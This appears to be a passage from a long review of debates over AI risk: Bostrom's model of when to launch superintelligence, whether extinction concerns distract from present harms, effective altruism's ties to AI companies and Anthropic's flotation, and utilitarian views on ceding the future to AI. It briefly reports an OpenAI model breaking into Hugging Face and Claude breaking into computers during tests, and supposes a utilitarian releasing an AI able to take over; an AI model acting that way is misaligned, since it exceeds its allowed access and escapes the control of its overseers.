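The waits are longest when the risk is high and research is slow but still useful, because fast research soon reduces the risk and very slow research isn't worth waiting for. If research achieved nothing, launching immediately would be best at a 95% risk, but not at 99%. People as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could still use the table to defend a pause of decades, as long as they thought research would reduce the risk in that time. Much of the disagreement about pausing would therefore remain even if everyone counted only people alive today.

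However, Bostrom's model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. He gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age, to get a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the real death rate, the best wait for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year is about ten years instead of eight months. If the risk started at 5% and fell at the same rate, it would still be best not to wait.

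### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, one on top of another. He first discounts future years at 3%, for people who care less about what happens later. They gain less from extra centuries of life, so they are more willing to wait for safety. He then supposes that life after the launch would be twice as good, so people lose more by waiting. Finally, he allows for most people valuing their next ten years more than ten years added to the end of a very long life. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately.

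| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| And diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

In the last column, discounting alone changes the result from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years, and doubling the quality of life changes it back. Nobody knows the right discount rate or the gain in quality of life well enough to plan by these results, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on them. Even the version with diminishing returns allows some alarming gambles. If a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, the wait is 4.4 years, and the launch then still has a 48% chance of killing everyone.

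The best launch date also varies from person to person. By Bostrom's basic formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly thirteen years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually mean launching sooner.

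### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not progress at a steady pace. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once a company has built it, researchers can test the real system before anyone deploys it widely and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the five after that. A 20% risk would fall to 14% in under four months and to 10.5% a year later. Another year would remove only half a percentage point. In his model that isn't worth the extra deaths, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

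Now suppose that AGI is five years away, that research will lower the risk by 5% a year until then, and that people could build it sooner if they tried. In the model, they should build it as fast as they can and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch it with a 10.5% risk instead of about 9.4%, but four and a half years earlier. At the real death rate, about 3.5% of the people now alive would die in those years, so hurrying is still slightly better.

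Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before deploying it. He also models safety tests during the pause. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than set a launch date in advance. He points out that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

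The advice depends on AGI being fairly harmless until someone deploys it, but the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. In Gan's model, a pause that starts too late can be worse than none. When Bostrom assumes that the death rate doubles once AGI exists, the best pause in the 20% example falls from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

It also depends on companies being able to pause. If they raced to AGI and competition then prevented them from pausing, they would launch at a 20% risk, not 10.5%. Bostrom notes that any lead the front-runner has is only a few months.

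He still prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. He is warier of broader bans. A national ban that exempted the armed forces could shift AI development to more secretive organisations, and a pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. Other risks he lists are overhang and a temporary ban becoming permanent.

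### What Bostrom leaves out

The most important omission is future generations. In 2003 Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years, and he hasn't withdrawn that claim. He leaves the best date for humanity as a whole to later work, which he says may never get done. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

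His basic formula gives a much longer wait for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. For that person, the drawback of waiting is the risk from everything except AI, which Carlsmith put at about 0.1% a year. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.1% instead of 2.5%, and assuming a future so long that the waiting time itself doesn't matter, lengthens the best wait from eight months to 29 years.

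Similar views appeared in earlier work. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, records that the person-affecting perspective favours speed. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept a higher risk.

People can care about both themselves and humanity. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the 20% example, they would wait 11 years and expect to live 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they were entirely selfish. Every wait in the table became at least four years.

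Bostrom writes that the paper's analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and in the comments he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it might be one part of a more plausible view, or might hold some seats in a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics gives each theory a share of the votes.

### What people want, and who decides

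The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), thinks this disclaimer doesn't fully excuse Bostrom. He reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing towards superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom can answer any objection by saying he was only exploring one moral theory. He also blames Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one about humanity's future for a time that may never come. He was especially worried that Dario Amodei would read the paper as encouragement, though by September Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

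Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar complaint in the comments. Bostrom answered that the restriction is in the paper's subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and that philosophers often work out what follows from a single theory, as he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers. That is a fair defence of the calculations but a weaker one of the conclusion, where Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it's appropriate only if future people don't count. When the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

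Kulveit's main objection was that even selfish-sounding people want more than years of good life. They want their children to be happy, they want the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Häggström agrees. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would think you were crazy rather than say 95%, or even 1%.

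Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but that people also have parents who may not live long enough to benefit. In the paper he suggests that the two roughly cancel out. This works for relatives who are already alive, but not for the grandchildren people hope to have, who have no interests in his model. Bostrom said the wish that the world should continue belonged in the analysis he had set aside. But living people have this wish, so a person-affecting view that counts what people want, and not only how long and how well they live, would have to include it.

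It is uncertain how strong this wish is. Bostrom told Habryka that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the plainest way didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. He is right, and even modest concern is enough to lengthen the wait from months to years.

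Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and Häggström thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to set out the trade-offs, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He also expects that whoever does decide won't have the most legitimate claim to do so. This explains why he left consent out, but the surgery comparison still fails because a surgical patient risks only their own life. People with ten years left to live and people with sixty would want superintelligence launched at different dates, and whichever group got its way would be risking the other's lives.

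Another reader criticized a footnote in which Bostrom says that x could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The simple model then gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people, with centuries of life for the rest. Hardly anyone would accept the second bargain, even though it would leave survivors to carry on. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, only shown that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing a random group of people differently from letting technology advance, and that the second bargain would leave people with extremely unequal lives.

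A successful launch might also benefit people very unequally. If only one person in a hundred got the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, average life expectancy would be 53.6 years, so launching would raise the average above 40 at any risk below 25%. But the other 99 would have faced that risk without gaining any years. Bostrom discusses how the timing affects the old, the sick and the poor, but says the question of who would benefit most is outside the paper's scope.

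One commenter asked why Bostrom hadn't estimated the chance of extending life without superintelligence. He agrees that it would make a big difference. If people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch AGI in fifty years, when the risk was minimal. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up such medicine, which would be another reason to leave any pause as late as possible. If people could somehow become safe both as individuals and as a civilisation, he wrote, the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace". Anyone who wants a long pause therefore has a reason to support research on ageing, because it would reduce the harm that waiting does to people alive today.

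## Does concern about extinction draw attention from present harms?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who agree with it are usually thinking of software that discriminates, deepfake pornography, misinformation and lost jobs. They make three separate claims: that talk of extinction draws public attention away from these harms, that it diverts money and lawmakers' time from them, and that the moral outlook behind it devalues people who are suffering now.

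In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He also asked why people shouldn't care about both extinction and present harms. Experiments can partly test whether people are able to do so.

### What reading about extinction does to people's other worries

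In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments they ran with 10,800 people in 2024. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the prose was similar across the three topics.

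Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines did raise people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the critics are right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for present harms. This is what happened to those ratings:

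| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February, 3,000 Americans | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June, 4,800 Americans | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June, 4,800 Americans | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
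| Likelihood | June, 4,800 Americans | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June, 4,800 Americans | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing many hypotheses (69 across the three studies). Only one result supports the critics, the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, and its p-value is just above 0.05. The fall is about a twentieth of the scale, and it didn't recur in the larger study a few weeks later. The only clear effect on present harms was in the opposite direction, with people who read about extinction in February becoming slightly more inclined to think AI could cause ordinary harms too.

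Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms might kill everyone.

This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't stop people worrying about bias or jobs, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't displace those issues in newspapers and parliaments. A survey respondent can rate every risk highly, while newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Because the control group read nothing, the experiments show what an article about extinction adds to readers' worries, but not what readers lose when an editor prints it instead of an article about wrongful arrests. Reading five headlines once may also have different effects from years of coverage.

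There is a little evidence about what public figures discuss. Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. Of these, 209 were about existential risk, almost as many as were about jobs (120) and human relationships (98) combined. But this is one podcast, and nobody knows what the guests would have talked about instead of existential risk.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, later tested which messages make people care about AI. They argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the story involves them. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.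 *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that one worry does sometimes crowd out another, but that this is the exception.

### Money and lawmakers' time

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) recounts a British House of Lords committee's warning that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee added that it couldn't rule out catastrophe. Its warning doesn't establish whether policymakers had been distracted.

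AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, thinks concern about extinction does draw attention from present harms. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that people first assume superintelligence is coming and then treat that assumption as a fixed constraint on policy. The debate then turns, it says, to how to align such a system, and citizens no longer get to ask what kinds of AI they want or who should build them. AlgorithmWatch also criticises an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on preparing for rapid AI progress because it never mentions the environmental damage from the energy AI uses.

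They are right that some company leaders talk as if superintelligence were inevitable. But their example of a pessimist who thinks this way is Yudkowsky, whose article in *Time* called for a worldwide shutdown of AI development. Nobody would propose that unless they thought people could still choose not to build superintelligence.

Their evidence about money is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, a figure from a 2023 forum post, and Britain's Alignment Project, which is backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. They also cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship programme as evidence about influence. It placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

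None of this shows that concern about extinction took anything away from work on present harms. To show that, we would need to know what the money would otherwise have paid for. Open Philanthropy's other main causes were global health and farm animals, so without AI safety it would probably have bought more bednets rather than funded many audits of algorithms used to administer welfare benefits. The critics' claim is more plausible for public money, because a government may pay for alignment research from the same technology budget that could support a regulator. Competition is also plausible within alignment research. Loi and colleagues worry that work on existential risk leaves too few resources for problems such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. Some work helps with both existential risk and present harms, though, because alignment training also reduces biased and abusive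 answers.

American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024, the year after the *Nature* editorial, and passed dozens of them. Talk of extinction clearly didn't stop lawmakers from working on AI, but the total doesn't show which harms they were working on. *Mapping AI Policy (2026)*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts policy measures by the harm they address, beginning with misinformation. Counting bills, hearings and enforcement staff in categories like these, before and after extinction became a popular subject, would be a much better test of the second claim.

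### If AI is a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put present harms first even if attention were unlimited. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which gave the count of state bills, argues that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They expect people to stay in control throughout.

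Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because more observation won't tell us whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than a takeover, because these harms come from people using AI for their own ends.

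The asteroid illustrates their point well, but it also supports their opponents' case. Astronomers were right to keep watching it while the chance of impact was 2%, and nobody can observe a future AI system in the same way.

They recommend resilience, meaning that society should become better at absorbing shocks whatever their source. For example, a fraudster might use AI to write emails that trick a company's employees. The model has no information that distinguishes such an email from an ordinary advertisement, so training it to refuse won't help much. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training will help more, and they work just as well when the fraudster doesn't use AI. Similarly, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI to plan it.

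Many of these measures should appeal to both camps. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency rules for developers, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and early-warning systems, all of which would help however AI develops. But they doubt that compromise can go much further, because some policies that protect against one danger make the other worse. Licences for powerful models and bans on publishing them might help contain a superintelligence, but would leave a few companies and governments with more power. Making powerful AI widely available would spread that power, but also make a dangerous system much harder to stop.

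This conflict is a more serious problem than distraction, because lawmakers who are short of time can hire more staff, but they can't both restrict powerful models and spread them widely. MIRI's draft agreement, which would limit chips and research, is close to the extreme case of what Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. As a review on Jotwell points out, they mainly object to restricting AI in advance, so their objection doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

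In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions would gain only a few months, because publicly available models are never far behind the best ones. They would use that time to help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their systems. They also report that, as of May 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. They blame the American system for giving so many people the power to block a decision. If they are right, people who talk about extinction are not the main reason Washington has done so little about present harms.

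The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The events of 2026 also count against their assumption that a system would have to prove itself in less important settings before anyone gave it access to important ones. Nobody decided to give Claude access to the computers it broke into during Anthropic's tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better security would have stopped it. That answer works for any disaster that people can recover from and do better next time, so resilience is a strong policy against cyberattacks but a much weaker one against extinction.

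### Does longtermism devalue people who are suffering now?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres make the harshest version of the moral charge. They coined the word TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they see as a single bundle: transhumanism, which favours enhancing people with technology; extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, which are related visions of a future transformed by technology; and rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their paper.

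Gebru and Torres argue that all seven ideologies in the bundle descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and that people who hold these views still share some of the eugenicists' prejudices, such as a preoccupation with IQ. They also blame the bundle for the race to build AGI. In their view, those who promise utopia and those who fear apocalypse share one project, whose workers are already treated badly and whose environmental damage falls mostly on marginalised groups. They add that calling this project "safety" helps companies avoid responsibility. They want engineers to build systems with a definite purpose, because nobody can design proper tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

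The point about testing is strong, and many people who fear extinction would agree with it. The history is less persuasive. An idea can have ugly origins and still be true, and the argument for preventing extinction doesn't depend on some people being more valuable than others. Prejudiced remarks by prominent people are good evidence about them, and perhaps about the communities that admire them, but not about whether AI is dangerous. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, doubts that the label is informative. It does put Sam Altman, who is building AGI, in the same category as rationalists who want governments to ban it. Torres's answer, as reported on DAIR's page about the paper, is that effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". That may be a fair description of Bostrom's vision of galaxies full of digital minds,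 but it doesn't apply to people who simply don't want AI to kill their children.

Torres made a more direct argument in a 2021 essay for *Aeon*, part of which appears in The Living Library's *Against longtermism*. Bostrom had described even the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples" in the long history of life, and had warned against wasting resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Torres concludes that, on this view, we needn't worry much about any future disaster that humanity would survive, however terrible it was for the victims. The essay also quotes Bostrom's line about priorities one to four without mentioning that he was describing what follows for utilitarians. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, grants that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are right but thinks they don't apply to later writers such as Ord, Greaves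 and MacAskill. These writers do show more sympathy for people alive now, but Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $100 of AI safety work could save a trillion lives makes a malaria charity look about as unimportant by comparison as Bostrom's arithmetic did.

Longtermists reply that caring equally about future people doesn't mean caring less about present ones, just as someone who comes to believe that a child in Bengal matters as much as a child next door doesn't stop loving the child next door. Critics answer that money, unlike affection, can't go to one group without leaving less for the other. Price, who wants attention for both kinds of risk, accepts that limited money and time force people to choose.

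Critics are right that money spent on reducing extinction risk can't also be spent on present harms. Suppose a foundation plans to spend $100 million on bednets, which save a life for every $4,000. If it moves half the money to AI safety, 12,500 people die whom it would have saved, whatever its staff feel about them. But any choice between causes has this effect, including a choice to fund malaria nets instead of cancer treatment, and we don't usually treat that choice as evidence of contempt for cancer patients.

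The foundation might also move the money for the sake of people alive today. If $1 billion achieves what Greaves and MacAskill assume, AI safety work saves more living people per dollar than bednets if the risk of AI killing everyone is 5%, but fewer if it is 0.12%, the sceptics' estimate. Two donors who care equally about the poor could therefore choose differently because they disagree about the size of that risk.

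That defence works for donors who count only living people. It doesn't address the complaint in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* that rich countries are choosing on everyone's behalf which danger matters most, while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones. It also does little to address the harms that AlgorithmWatch investigates, because usually nobody dies when software wrongly denies someone a benefit or a camera system leads the police to the wrong person. Loi and colleagues are right that dignity and justice get little weight in such calculations because they are hard to count. This has little to do with longtermism, because a donor who ignored the future and ranked causes by lives saved would still put discrimination far below malaria.

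Loi and colleagues go further and say that a longtermist can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up longtermism's method. Greaves and MacAskill's version of longtermism leaves room for serious moral rules, so it wouldn't permit violating people's rights merely because the estimated benefits were greater. But a donor who declines to fund a human rights group violates nobody's rights, so the estimated benefits would nearly always decide where donations go. Coefficient Giving avoids this only by splitting its budget between worldviews.

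Longtermists could also take up one of AlgorithmWatch's suggestions. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate and so fail to prevent a catastrophe. They think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they admit the argument needs empirical research. The AI safety leaders who asked in February for more work on preventing AI-enabled human takeover already accept part of this argument, since courts, elections and a free press help stop a small group from seizing power.

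## Is the movement too close to the AI industry?

Effective altruists have funded, advised and worked for some of the companies whose AI they fear. Some critics conclude that the movement is so dependent on AI companies that it can't stop them, while others conclude that it is using its position to hold AI back.

### Grants, investments and marriages

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. The foundation expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation.

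The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round and Dustin Moskovitz took part. According to KQED, a spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit last year to avoid profiting personally.

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Torres (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that MacAskill had been Bankman-Fried's moral adviser since they met for lunch in 2012. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors, which ended that particular tie.

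People have moved between the movement and the companies too. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Carlsmith joined it from Open Philanthropy. Effective altruists also hold senior alignment posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell in 2010 about his own donations, but he now distances himself from the movement, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

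### What the flotation changed

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, so the pledge was worth about $112 billion at the offer price (7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8).

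The founders' pledge is the largest of several promises. These are their approximate values at $83 a share:

| Promise | Value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable, with no recipients named |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Not for lobbying or political giving |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Most can't sell or give theirs until next spring |
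| Anthropic's matching of employees' gifts | $46 billion | Up to three shares for each one given |

Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects billions of dollars to flow to the movement, but that is a guess about where the donors will give. At least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Even a small share of the money would matter, because 1% of the founders' pledge is about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

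Every $10 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of the founders' pledge by about $13 billion. A law that stopped companies from training stronger models would probably lower the price, so a charity hoping for some of this money has a financial reason to want no such law. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar point about the people who check AI companies' work. Redwood Research, which is funded by Coefficient Giving, helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public.

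### Can they oppose companies they depend on?

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to oppose them and too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

The financial conflict of interest is real, and some of those who have one admit it. Carlsmith wrote that he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he was taking shares at all, since his job includes helping to decide what Claude's character should be, and an honest judgement might one day cost him a lot of money.

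But a financial stake in an AI company doesn't always stop people from speaking out. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, later called for a pause and then for a ban on superintelligence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly warned about extinction when he resigned from Anthropic in September, two months before his equity vested.

These are people who spoke out, though, and nobody can count the ones who didn't. A charity might drop a plan to campaign for a pause without anyone outside hearing of it. A commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a forum post about whether to race to superintelligence "safely" or not at all, thinks most of the movement's money and power supports racing. Donors could reduce the conflict by selling their shares as soon as they are allowed to and giving charities cash with no conditions.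 The co-founders may have to wait up to a year to sell.

### Is it better to have cautious people at the frontier?

The usual defence of working at an AI company is that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it had better be someone careful. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is mostly critical of Anthropic but lists several points in the company's favour: its models misbehave less than OpenAI's, its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and it has probably led competitors to improve some of their safety practices.

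As a hypothetical example, suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence first, and its doing so would carry half the risk of a rival doing so. Having Anthropic in the race then lowers the overall risk by a sixth. But another strong competitor puts everyone under more pressure to hurry. If that pressure raised the risk from every company by more than a fifth, the world would be safer without Anthropic in the race.

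Anthropic may also not have enough of a lead over its rivals to use for safety work. CA23 expects it to have less than a month to spare when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) isn't sure whether it's moral to build such a dangerous technology because you think you can do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He complains that when an interviewer asked Dario Amodei whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei began talking about Coxon's resignation instead. Amodei has since proposed legislation, which answers part of this complaint, but he still opposes a pause.

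OpenAI's board shows that giving cautious people formal control of a company does little good if its employees and investors can overrule them. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, when Daniela Amodei was starting a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and in November 2023 voted with three other directors to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. The board said Altman hadn't been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

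Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Whether being the best option justifies working there depends on the job. Someone who finds a way to detect deception has a better case for working there than someone who makes the next model more powerful, even if both own the same amount of company stock.

### Did the movement speed up the race?

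Timnit Gebru argued in *Effective altruism is pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety* that the movement had helped create a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Although Altman may have liked making this claim about a critic, he was well placed to know why he and his colleagues founded OpenAI.

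The movement did harm in this way only if it made dangerous AI arrive sooner and people lost time they would have used to make it safer. That harm must also outweigh the benefit of the movement's safety work. If a year of research lowers the risk by two percentage points, for example, and the movement brought dangerous AI forward by six months, its safety work must have lowered the risk by more than one point to outweigh the lost research. Nobody has measured either effect.

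Open Philanthropy's grant mattered to OpenAI at the time, making up more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI has said it raised in donations as a non-profit. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and far more later. Without the grant, OpenAI might have grown more slowly for a year or two, or turned to commercial investors sooner.

The founding of Anthropic probably did more to speed up AI development. It gave OpenAI a strong competitor and attracted researchers and investors who might not have gone to another company. Anthropic had a chatbot ready before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. This suggests its leaders took the danger seriously, but the race started anyway and Anthropic joined it.

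Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017 without help from effective altruists, and chips were getting cheaper. Rich companies would eventually have noticed that larger models worked better. The movement probably brought powerful AI forward by a few months to a couple of years, mainly through the people it inspired and the companies they started, but this is only a judgement and can't be tested.

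The benefit is just as hard to establish. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist whom eNCA interviewed at an effective altruism conference, thinks nobody would take AI risk very seriously today without the movement's pioneers. A sceptic writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* sees no clear evidence that AI safety work has improved the course of AI, and points out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* introduced the public to a dangerous machine in 1968. But AI safety researchers have also developed methods for testing models, and companies now use such methods to decide whether to release them.

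### Would utilitarians give the future away?

Williams's complaint about handing the future to AI resembles an argument in Dan Hendrycks's *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and fears that AI could cause human extinction. He has also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, for a salary of $1 and no equity, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*.

Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, whoever has it. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than people from the same resources, the theory would favour giving those resources to the AI systems. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise in which such systems get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks says people would then be living in a terrarium, though 0.01% of the Milky Way is still about ten million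 stars.

That compromise also gives utilitarians a reason to keep humans alive. They would give up only one part in ten thousand of the total, so even a slight doubt about their theory should persuade them. Hendrycks replies that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. People might vote to keep AI under human control permanently, and a utilitarian who thought this would waste most of the future might release an AI that could take over.

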